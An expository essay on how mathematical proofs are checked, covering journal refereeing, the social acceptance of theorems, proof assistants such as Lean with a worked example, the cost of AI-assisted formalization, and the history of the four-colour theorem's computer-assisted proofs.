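# How mathematicians verify proofs too long or too novel for people to check

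## How do mathematicians ordinarily decide that a proof is correct?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. Once a statement has a proof, mathematicians call it a theorem and build on it, often without reading the proof again, so it matters how they decide that the proof is correct. For most of the subject's history, they have done this by reading it. Colleagues go through the argument, a journal asks an expert to go through it again, and later users find some of the errors the first readers missed. This procedure is looser than outsiders tend to expect. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have produced a growing number of proofs that are too long or too novel to check this way, and AI systems now write proofs too.

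### The full chain and the printed argument

In principle, a proof is a chain of steps that starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Each later step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. For example, a textbook can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even: the numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. The full chain must also include the definition of "even", the law of arithmetic that permits the factoring, and the fact that a + b is a whole number, with the last two derived from the axioms.

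Hardly anyone writes out every logical step of a proof. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to in *Principia Mathematica*. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis remark that its three enormous volumes did not get beyond the elementary facts of arithmetic. They also cite an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis.

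Journals print arguments from which an expert could reconstruct the full chain of logical steps. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, Greiffenhagen (2024) points out that authors deliberately leave steps out because a fully detailed proof would be too long for a reader to take in. Readers differ in which missing steps they can supply. The mathematician Ralph Boas joked that if Bochner called something obvious, you could work it out in half an hour, but if von Neumann did, you would need three months and genius.

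Philosophers disagree about how informal proofs relate to formal ones. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes what he calls the standard view, that a proof is rigorous if and only if one can routinely translate it into a formal proof. Formal derivations are long and fragile, so it is hard to see how people who never write them could reliably meet that standard. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, answers that mathematicians have working habits that make informal arguments robust. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts Avigad's observations but thinks they suit critics of the standard view just as well.

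In practice, asking for more detail can help settle disputes over a proof. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers, contradict one another, which would have been a catastrophe if true. Critics pointed to a subtle flaw in one step, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, use the episode to show how such disputes normally end.

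### What a referee does with a manuscript

Authors usually post a paper online as a preprint and submit it to a journal, whose editor looks for a referee, an expert who advises on publication. (ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) says that mathematicians are likely to completely ignore a proof of a famous conjecture posted by a stranger.) At the most prestigious journals, well-known mathematicians first give quick opinions on whether the result matters. Somebody else, often younger, then does the technical refereeing, checking that the proofs are right. Usually one person does this. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average time at eight to ten hours, though one thought 50 hours was not unusual and another recalled spending about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing one paper.

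Referees look for the main structure of the argument and then for the places where it could fail. Few read line by line. One interviewee, given a 70-page paper on a well-known problem, opens it at page 37, because anyone who has worked on the problem knows that the difficulty must be about there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent and "simply believed the second part". Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods used to prove it, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. They also consider the author's record, and check a newcomer's work more carefully than that of someone whose earlier theorems have held up.

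This is partly because it takes much less effort to follow an argument on the assumption that somebody has already checked the details than to read it as if every detail might be wrong (Skopenkov, 2021, *On different reliability standards in current mathematical research*).

Editors disagree about how much checking to ask of referees. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, wrote to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six thought a referee should check all proofs in detail, and five thought checking some of them was enough. One of the six added that in practice he or she would be happy with a referee who checked some. On average, the editors guessed that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. With only 13 replies, that figure is little more than an impression, though it comes from people who read referee reports as part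 of their job.

Referees seldom find an error that invalidates a result. Much more often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, and the author can resolve most gaps by explaining. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in 1993, had a gap that he could not resolve this way. Nick Katz, one of the referees, had been emailing Wiles questions that he answered easily, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, needed about a year to get around it.

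So acceptance by a journal is weaker evidence of correctness than the word "refereed" suggests. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study recognize this. They hold the author responsible for correctness and value peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty". Some evidence suggests that mathematical referees apply a common standard. Geist and colleagues measured how far referees agreed on whether to accept a paper, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.13 for four journals and conferences in the neurosciences and information sciences. But that is a single conference, and two referees can agree to accept a paper when both have missed the same mistake.

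### What happens after publication

De Millo and colleagues argued that a social process that extends beyond refereeing, and not formal logic, determines what mathematicians believe. They described a proof as a message. Its author tries it out on a colleague at a blackboard, then in a seminar, then in a draft, and thinks again if nobody believes it. After publication, readers put the theorem into their own terms, simplify it, generalize it and look for other proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers leave the same remainder as a perfect square, and by 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty. Mathematicians also use the theorem in other proofs, and they trust it more if no contradiction results. When Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a technique in set theory, in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood it. Others then reworked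 it in algebraic terms and connected it to familiar ideas, and graduate students now learn it routinely.

Greiffenhagen's interviews support much of this description. People typically find mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and the person who finds one is often the author. A paper that nobody uses therefore does not become more certain as it ages.

Repetition can also fail to settle whether a proof is correct. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake, though both had good reason to look for one. A third group eventually produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to think, apparently still without an identified error. Both original proofs involved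 heavy calculation, which is especially hard to check by reading.

An account of how mathematicians come to believe a proof does not by itself explain why that belief should be true. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years. As De Millo and colleagues would point out, another mathematician found the flaw, not a formal system. But the proof contained a definite wrong step, and anyone who looked in the right place would have found it. The social process explains why somebody looked, but explaining why everyone then agreed also requires the logic of the proof.

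The article was mainly a criticism of program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that software works. It argued that people can never come to believe such proofs, because nobody reads them and so no social process can act on them. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, objected that the article drew wrong conclusions about verification from excellent observations. The later success of proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, also counts against the article's prediction.

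### Taking other people's word

Most people who use a theorem have not checked its proof, and often they could not. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gives the general argument for why this can be reasonable. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B does not, but B has good reasons to think A has done the necessary work. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not follow the evidence. If B insisted on checking everything personally, B would have fewer and cruder beliefs.

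Hardwig's main example is a 99-author physics paper about 47 particle events. Many of its authors would not know how a given number in it was obtained. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. He added that a chain of people who trust one another must end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters a great deal for long proofs.

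Mathematicians can realistically check a short proof in their own field, but they can hardly check one that would take a year to read. This limits the traditionalist objection that the argument carries over only weakly to mathematics because a mathematician, unlike a physicist without an accelerator, can always check the result. Geist et al. report that some of their colleagues do check proofs themselves, while many others treat published theorems as black boxes. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) also acknowledges that mathematicians often have to judge a theorem without access to its proof.

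According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. This makes sense because different experts check in different ways. If three readers worked independently and each had an even chance of catching a given mistake, all three would miss it one time in eight. But extra readers don't help catch a mistake in a "standard" passage that they all skip.

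### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture shows the system working well. The conjecture, which Henri Poincaré raised in 1904, is that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge is a three-dimensional sphere, however distorted, if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the space. Between November 2002 and July 2003, Perelman posted three preprints, about 70 pages in all, that proved this and a good deal more, but he never submitted them to a journal.

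Perelman's papers were terse, and experts could not tell at once whether they were complete. But he had built on Richard Hamilton's programme, which deforms a space gradually so that its curvature evens out, and some people knew that programme well. Perelman lectured on the proof in the United States in 2003 and answered questions. Several teams then wrote the argument out. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they worked through it. By 2006 they had released a full version, as had Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian had released one the length of a book. Each was far longer than the original. Kleiner and Lott reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, all of which they said could be repaired with his own methods.

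All this took several teams of specialists about three years, for 70 pages. An ordinary paper gets one referee for a day or two.

### Why length defeats checking

Davis (1972) suggested that nobody ever carries out a step of a proof with complete certainty, only with some probability of success. The consequence is simple arithmetic. If each step has a chance p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, then a proof of n steps is free of error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let p be 1 in 1,000, which is a careful mathematician:

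| Steps in the proof | Probability of no error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 700 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

At 10,000 steps, the chance that a proof is flawless is about 1 in 22,000. To raise that chance to 99%, the author would have to cut the error rate to one step in a million. Viteri (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, starts from the same calculation and calls the result a paradox, since mathematicians are very confident of long proofs.

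Part of the answer is that the formula treats every error as fatal, and most are not. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) describes incorrect proofs of correct statements as too abundant to catalogue, and *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* finds flawed proofs of true claims much more common than false claims. Referees rely on this, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) reports that many tell the editor they don't need to see a revision because the author will surely be able to deal with the problems.

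Klowden and Tao explain why flawed proofs can usually be repaired. A good proof has a strategy: it isolates the main difficulty and handles it with methods similar to ones that have worked before. A misplaced sign can ruin a calculation without affecting the strategy, and someone who understands the strategy can redo the calculation. Viteri explains why mathematicians become confident in a proof. Readers reason backwards as well as forwards, so a plausible conclusion raises their trust in the steps that led to it. In his model, confidence can then jump to near certainty even though each step remains open to doubt. That confidence is not necessarily deserved, since a community could presumably become nearly certain of a false theorem in the same way.

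Repairing a proof also requires a reader who understands the whole argument, and a proof can be too long, too reliant on computation or too novel for that. Klowden and Tao note that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that mathematicians tend to check only the most important results carefully line by line. An extreme case is Frederick Almgren's proof about the smoothness of minimal surfaces, a 1,728-page preprint. Thomas Hales, quoted by Geist and colleagues, wrote that he would consider himself lucky to get through it in a year.

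In a computer-assisted proof, part of the argument is a calculation that no person could repeat by hand. A referee can read the reasoning around it and even the program, but cannot check the calculation step by step as they would a written proof.

Even a short proof can be too hard for readers to check if its ideas are new. Referees find a paper's weak point by knowing how such arguments usually go wrong, and that knowledge is of little help when the ideas are unfamiliar. One of Greiffenhagen's editors said that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can really read all the details. Formal checking does not easily solve this problem, because, as *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) points out, somebody must understand every detail of an informal proof before turning it into a formal derivation.

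## How does a computer check a proof?

Proofs in journals leave out most of the logical steps, but a proof assistant needs every step written in a formal language. Rewriting a proof this way is called formalization.

Proof assistants work because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program can always decide whether a given formal proof proves a statement, but no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005), take this as the basis of the technology.

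### Language, rules and tactics

A formal language has a grammar so strict that a program can read it in only one way, and every term is defined using earlier terms. A proof in this language starts from axioms and theorems that already have formal proofs, and a short list of rules determines which new statements can be added. One rule allows "B" after "A" and "if A then B". Another allows "A" after "A and B". A program can apply such rules by comparing patterns of symbols, whatever A and B are about. *HOL Light*, an overview of the proof assistant of that name, lists only ten basic rules.

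Writing out each rule by hand is tedious, but users of Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn began in 1968, had to do it because the system had no automation. Today, people using proof assistants mostly write tactics, which are commands that search for the steps. A tactic might simplify an expression or find the arithmetic that links two equations. In *Verified Collaboration*, de Moura (2025) compares tactics to moves in a game, where the screen shows what remains to be proved and each move changes it. The resulting steps then go to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that alone decides whether a proof is valid.

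### A small proof, line by line

Leonardo de Moura started the proof assistant Lean in 2013. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m : ℕ, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : ℕ, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : ℕ, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  rw [hm, hn, mul_add]
```

The `import` line loads Mathlib, the main library of formalized mathematics for Lean. The next three lines are the formal statement. They introduce two natural numbers, a and b, and two assumptions about them. The assumption `ha` is that a is twice some number m, and `hb` is the same for b. The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The claim is `∃ k : ℕ, a + b = 2 * k`, which means that a + b = 2k for some natural number k. The word `by` opens the proof.

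- `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` unpacks the first assumption. It gives us a particular number m and the equation a = 2m, under the name `hm`.
- `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` does the same for b.
- `use m + n` proposes m + n as the number k. What remains to be proved is a + b = 2(m + n).
- `rw` rewrites this equation. It replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then applies `mul_add`, Mathlib's name for the law that lets us multiply out the bracket. Both sides are now 2m + 2n, and the proof is finished.

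If we had proposed m × n by mistake, the last line would have failed with an error, and Lean would not have accepted the theorem. We could also replace the last line with `linarith`, a tactic that works out the arithmetic automatically. De Moura uses it to finish a similar proof about odd numbers.

### Theorems as types

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and a type checker rejects a program that multiplies a number by text. Lean checks proofs the same way. It treats a theorem as a type and a proof of the theorem as an object of that type. A false statement corresponds to a type with no objects, provided the logic is consistent.

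A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that some k exists is a pair consisting of a number and a proof that this number has the required property. So `sum_of_evens` is a function that takes two numbers, a and b, along with proofs that they are even, and returns the number m + n along with a proof that a + b is twice that number. The tactics in the example are instructions for building this function.

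The kernel checks the proof by working out the function's type and comparing it with the type in the theorem's statement. *Construction-Verification* (2026) describes this as type-checking a program, and adds that the result can be trusted only if the system's logic is consistent.

### Why the search program can be wrong

Tactics are large, complicated programs, and volunteers wrote many of them. If a bug in a tactic could produce a false theorem, nobody should have much confidence in what it proves. Two designs from around 1970 prevent this problem.

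While trying to save memory, Robin Milner found one way for a computer to check proofs. His early experiments kept running out of memory because a full record of each proof took up so much space. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) recount in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that he made "theorem" a protected type of data in the programming language ML. Only the rules of the logic could create an object of this type, so the object's existence showed that the rules had been applied correctly, and Milner no longer had to store the proof. People call this the LCF approach, after his system. An LCF tactic, a program that helps build proofs, can crash or fail to prove what it was meant to, but it can create a theorem only through the kernel, the code that implements the rules. This restriction makes tactics harder to write.

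In de Bruijn's approach, the system stores the whole proof so that a separate program can check it. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a system meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. A proof may take up several megabytes, but the checker can be short enough for a mathematician or logician to inspect, and anyone who still doubts the result can write another one.

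People have written independent proof checkers for Lean. De Moura mentions checkers in C/C++, Rust and Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of independent checkers, went live in April 2026, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. A second checker is useful because kernels can have soundness bugs, which let them accept a proof of something false, and two separately written programs are less likely to have the same bug.

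### Axioms and "sorry"

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the official reference manual, lists three axioms that mathematicians routinely use in Lean:

- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, they are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type is not empty, one may pick an object from it, even with no method for finding one. Lean's proof that every statement is either true or false rests on this axiom.
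- `Quot.sound`: if we decide to treat certain objects as the same, they become equal in the new type that results. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 15 are the same hour.

Users can add their own axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent. A user who declares a false statement as an axiom can then prove 2 = 5 in one line.

In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet, so that a team can state a theorem, build on it and fill the gap later. It uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. Lean warns when a theorem's own proof contains `sorry`. But if the theorem's own proof is complete, the editor still shows its mark of approval, even when the proof relies on another theorem that contains `sorry`.

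A user can find such gaps by typing `#print axioms sum_of_evens` below the theorem. Lean then lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those used by the theorems it cites. The list should contain no axioms other than the three standard ones. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing.

### Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

The main proof assistants start from different logics. This table draws on the 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* and on work by Paulson and colleagues.

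| System | Foundation | What happens to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Dependent type theory | Stored as an object |
| Rocq | Calculus of inductive constructions, also a dependent type theory | Stored as an object |
| Isabelle/HOL | Classical higher-order logic | Checked as it runs; no need to store it |
| HOL Light | Classical higher-order logic | Checked as it runs; no need to store it |

In a dependent type theory, a type can depend on a value. For example, "list of n numbers" is a different type for each n. Higher-order logic has simpler types, so a user has to express the length of the list some other way. Rocq, formerly called Coq, does not assume that every statement is true or false, though users can add this as an axiom. Isabelle is a framework for several logics, and Isabelle/HOL is the version most people use.

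These differences matter less because theorems can be translated between systems. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) describes translating a HOL Light library of more than 20,000 theorems, mostly in analysis and topology, into Rocq.

### Length and cost

Formal proofs are long partly because they include the steps an expert reader would supply. They also need every earlier result they use, and if the library lacks one, somebody has to formalize it first. Pictures and examples don't count as definitions. One textbook on algebraic combinatorics takes five pages, with drawings and worked examples, to define the Bender–Knuth involution, a way of rearranging tables of numbers. When AI agents formalized the book, they wrote two different definitions of it, both wrong at first.

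Barendregt and Wiedijk put the formal version of a text at about four times the file size of the original, a ratio they called the de Bruijn factor. The ratio varies widely. *The "de Bruijn factor"*, a web page of measurements, lists 0.44 for a page of number theory and 8.8 for a page of topological analysis. The web page also suggests that people tend to choose texts that suit their system, which would explain why the ratio is so often near four.

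The labour was a bigger obstacle than the length. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a forty-hour work-week, ten times as long as writing the page the ordinary way. At that rate, a 500-page book would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years.

By 2026, AI systems had made formalization far cheaper. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used agents running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus to formalize a combinatorics textbook of just over 500 pages. The agents produced about 130,000 lines of Lean in a week, at an estimated cost of around $100,000, or $200 a page. If a page used to take forty hours to formalize, that is equivalent to $5 an hour. The estimate is rough because the logs did not record how much text the system could reuse at a discount. Without any discount, the cost would have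 been $430,000.

Several of these researchers work at Meta, but an academic got a similar result with a different model and proof checker, which is independent evidence that formalization can be cheap. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) left OpenAI's coding agent running in a loop with a checker called Megalodon. The agent wrote about 130,000 lines based on a topology textbook for roughly $100 in subscription fees. Urban had not finished the book, and some proofs still had gaps, so his cost is not directly comparable with Meta's.

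AI-written formal proofs can be very long. Urban's proof of the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result, runs to more than 10,000 lines. *FormaTheoria* (2026) compares an AI-written Lean proof of the Odd Order theorem, a landmark result about finite groups, with an earlier one that people wrote in Rocq. The Lean version is about fifteen times as long. The difference in length doesn't measure the difference in work, because the two languages differ and the Rocq proof could use a library that already contained much of the necessary group theory.

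Research papers are harder to formalize than textbooks because they can cite anything ever published. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates how long it would take to formalize the 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026. At the old textbook rate, it would take 6,640 hours. Cook guesses that research is twenty times harder, which gives 132,800 hours, and compares that with the 17 hours OpenAI needed. He concludes that the effort required has fallen by four orders of magnitude. I would not go that far, because the factor of twenty is a guess and 17 hours on a company's computers is not the same as 17 hours of one person's labour. OpenAI published the Lean proof, so outsiders can check it, but they can't tell from it how much labour and computing the formalization took.

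### How this differs from a calculation or an AI's opinion

A computer could test a billion pairs of even numbers without finding an odd sum, but that would not prove that the next pair has an even sum. The Lean proof covers every pair, because a and b stand for any numbers that satisfy the assumptions. Computer algebra programs, which manipulate formulas, come closer to proof, but Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that they contain bugs and cannot express the conditions under which a step is valid. Such a program may simplify x/x to 1 without the condition that x is not zero. In Lean, one has to prove that condition to take the step.

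A formal proof can also contain a calculation. The kernel can carry it out, though often slowly. Lean can instead run the calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the answer. The `#print axioms` command then lists `Lean.trustCompiler`. According to Lean's reference manual, such a proof depends on the whole compiler being correct, and the usual external checkers cannot verify it.

A language model used to judge whether a proof is correct is acting as a referee. It may be a good one, but its judgment can be wrong. When the same model writes a proof in Lean, the kernel checks the proof just as it would check the output of a tactic, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Most of the 30,000 or so agents that Gloeckle and colleagues launched never got a contribution accepted, often for technical reasons. This wasted money but did not make the finished proofs any less valid.

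The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what the textbook meant, so Gloeckle and colleagues relied on language models for this. AI reviewers compared the statements with the book, and people checked only some of the important ones. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a collection of 24 economics and computing papers in almost a million lines of Lean. As of July 2026, an AI reviewer had judged the statements in the 20 fully formalized papers to be faithful, but people had not yet checked them.

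## Can a proof rest on a calculation that no person can repeat?

The four-colour theorem was the first famous theorem whose proof depended on a computer. According to the theorem, any map whose countries are each in one piece can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border, rather than just a point, get different colours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to October 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of a map. The first correct proof came in 1976 and took 1,200 hours of computing. Over the next three decades, mathematicians reduced how much of the proof people had to take on trust, while philosophers argued about whether it was a proof in the old sense.

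### Kempe's proof and its flaw

A map can be turned into a graph by placing a point, called a vertex, in each country and drawing a line, called an edge, between two vertices whenever their countries share a border. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there, which is the number of neighbours its country has. Adding edges never makes a graph easier to colour, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, which are graphs in which every region is a triangle, including the outer one.

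Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and regions. In a triangulation each region has three edges and each edge borders two regions, so 3F = 2E. Replacing F with 2E/3 gives V − E/3 = 2, or 6V − 2E = 12. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees of all the vertices add up to 2E. Therefore

sum of (6 − degree) over all vertices = 6V − 2E = 12.

In an icosahedron, for example, each of the twelve vertices has degree 5 and contributes 1 to the total. Because the total is positive, every triangulation has at least one vertex of degree 5 or less.

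Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, built his 1879 proof on this fact. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Removing a vertex of degree 5 or less leaves a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. If it is always possible to put the vertex back and give it one of those four colours, the original map did not need five, which contradicts the supposition.

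A vertex with three or fewer neighbours is easy to put back, since at least one colour is free. If it has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, for example red, blue, green and yellow in that order around the vertex. The red neighbour and every vertex that can be reached from it by stepping only on red and green vertices form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring.

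- If the chain does not contain the green neighbour, swap its colours. The red neighbour turns green, and red is free for the removed vertex.
- If the chain does contain the green neighbour, it forms a closed loop together with the removed vertex. The blue neighbour is on one side of the loop and the yellow one on the other. A blue-yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour cannot cross the loop, so it never reaches the yellow neighbour. Swap its colours, and blue is free.

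This part of the proof is correct, and every later proof of the theorem uses it. Kempe's mistake was in the case of five neighbours. One colour must then appear twice, on neighbours that are not next to each other. Neighbours 1 to 5, numbered clockwise, might be red, blue, red, green and yellow. If no blue-green chain connects 2 to 4, or no blue-yellow chain connects 2 to 5, a single swap frees blue. Otherwise Kempe made two swaps. The blue-green loop separates 3 from 5, so he could turn 3 yellow by swapping the colours on its red-yellow chain. The blue-yellow loop separates 1 from 4, so he could turn 1 green by swapping the colours on its red-green chain.

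| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | red | blue | red | green | yellow |
| After, as Kempe expected | green | blue | yellow | green | yellow |

Red would then be free. Either swap is safe alone, but the two loops can cross at a blue vertex. The first swap may then turn some yellow vertices in the blue-yellow loop red. That breaks the loop, so the red-green chain at 1 may reach 4, in which case the second swap turns 4 red.

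Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890. He could not repair the proof, but he used the parts that still held to show that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken, who eventually proved the theorem, credited Kempe's paper with most of the basic ideas they needed.

### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's strategy still works if something else can replace the vertex of degree 5. A configuration is a small patch of a triangulation, with the degree of each vertex specified. It is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them but cannot contain any.

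Discharging is a way to show that a set is unavoidable. We give each vertex a charge of 6 minus its degree, so the total is 12, as above. We can assume from here on that no vertex has degree below 5, since Kempe dealt with those. Vertices of degree 5 have charge 1, those of degree 6 have charge 0, and all others have negative charge. We then move charge between neighbours by some fixed rule. The total remains 12, so some vertex must still have positive charge, and we can work out what its surroundings must look like.

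The simplest example is a set that Paul Wernicke found in 1904. Discharging gives a short proof that it is unavoidable, meaning that every such triangulation has a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 5 or 6. Suppose a triangulation has no such pair, and each vertex of degree 5 gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to each of its neighbours. Those neighbours all have degree 7 or more, so the vertex gets nothing back and ends at 0. Vertices of degree 6 remain at 0. A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1 and would need six neighbours of degree 5 to become positive, but then two of those would be next to each other, contrary to the assumption. A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do vertices of higher degree. No vertex ends up positive, but the total charge is 12, which is a contradiction.

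Neither of Wernicke's two configurations is known to be reducible, so one has to look for larger ones. The vertices that surround a configuration form its ring. To test a configuration, a program lists every way to colour the ring and marks the colourings that extend inwards. It then marks any colouring that a Kempe swap can always turn into a marked one, whatever the rest of the map is like, and repeats this until it finds no more. If every colouring is now marked, the configuration is D-reducible. If not, one can sometimes replace the configuration with something smaller before colouring the map, which restricts the ring colourings that can occur. If all of those are marked, the configuration is C-reducible.

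George Birkhoff reduced a patch of four degree-5 vertices in 1913. The ring around it has six vertices and 31 essentially different colourings, few enough for a person to check. Of these, 16 extend to the patch directly and the other 15 do so after colour swaps. A ring of 14 vertices has 199,291 colourings, according to Wilson, and the computing time grew about fourfold with each vertex added.

Heinrich Heesch, who invented discharging, thought that a suitable set might need about 10,000 configurations. In 1971 a single configuration briefly seemed to be enough. Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven, found a configuration with a ring of 14 and showed that the theorem would follow if that configuration was D-reducible. Heesch recognized it from his list of D-reducible configurations, but Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway. News of a proof had already started to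 spread when the computer found, after 26 hours, that the configuration was not D-reducible.

### Appel and Haken's proof

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken began work at the University of Illinois in 1972. They first looked for an unavoidable set of configurations that seemed likely to be reducible, and left the time-consuming tests until later. For three years they used a program for the discharging. By the end of 1975 every improvement required rewriting much of the program, so they switched to discharging by hand.

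Appel and Haken finished their proof of the four-colour theorem in June 1976, after using 1,200 hours on three computers. They had analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and more than 2,000 configurations by machine. The final proof combined a discharging procedure of 487 rules with the reduction of 1,482 configurations, none with a ring larger than 14. Only the reductions were hopeless to repeat by hand. Appel and Haken estimated that a single difficult configuration would take a person five years of 40-hour weeks.

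The hand-checked part had its own problems. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped read the sections as they were written. Appel's daughter Laurel then went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days. Haken took the ease of these repairs as a sign that the proof was stable. If one configuration failed, others could replace it, so in effect there were thousands of proofs. This is a good reason to believe the theorem, but a weaker reason to believe that the published argument was complete, since someone has to find each failure before anyone can repair it.

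The paper appeared in the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* in 1977. Its referees checked the discharging from the complete notes and the reductions with an independent program. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, went through about 40% of the unavoidability argument for his thesis and found an error in the discharging, which people had done and refereed by hand. Appel and Haken corrected it and included the corrections in their 1989 book, *Every Planar Map Is Four Colorable*.

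### What the later proofs removed

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof in 1993 and soon gave up. To check the reductions, they would have had to write programs and type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. (Appel and Haken give 1,482.) But the part meant for human readers worried them more. They wrote in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) that, as far as they knew, no one had made a complete independent check of it. That is hard to reconcile with Appel and Haken's account of the refereeing, unless the referees' check was incomplete.

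Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas spent a year on their own proof of the four colour theorem, using Appel and Haken's method but only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Some of the proof is short enough to check by eye. A vertex of degree d starts with a charge of 10(6 − d), and the rules let each neighbour pass it at most 5, so it ends with at most 60 − 5d, which is never positive when d is 12 or more. Degrees 5 and 6 can also be checked by hand, with a finite case analysis. Degrees 7 to 11 take about 13,000 lines, many of which require some thought.

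The 13,000 lines are in a format that a program could check in about 20 minutes on a workstation of the time, and people could also read individual lines. The reductions took about three hours, and the four mathematicians compared the results of two independently written programs. In C-reduction, replacing a configuration with a smaller one can accidentally join a vertex to itself, which makes a colouring impossible. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) allows only replacements that contract at most four edges, for which it is easy to check that this does not happen.

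They acknowledged that nobody had proved the correctness of the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions, or of the hardware. But they thought a person was far more likely to slip during so much case-checking than the same computer error was to appear on every machine and compiler they used. The comparison is fair for hardware, but it does not cover a mistake in the program's logic, which would produce the same wrong answer everywhere. Gonthier makes this objection in *Formal Proof*, arguing that rerunning the code is weak evidence because it cannot reveal the programmer's errors, which are the most common kind.

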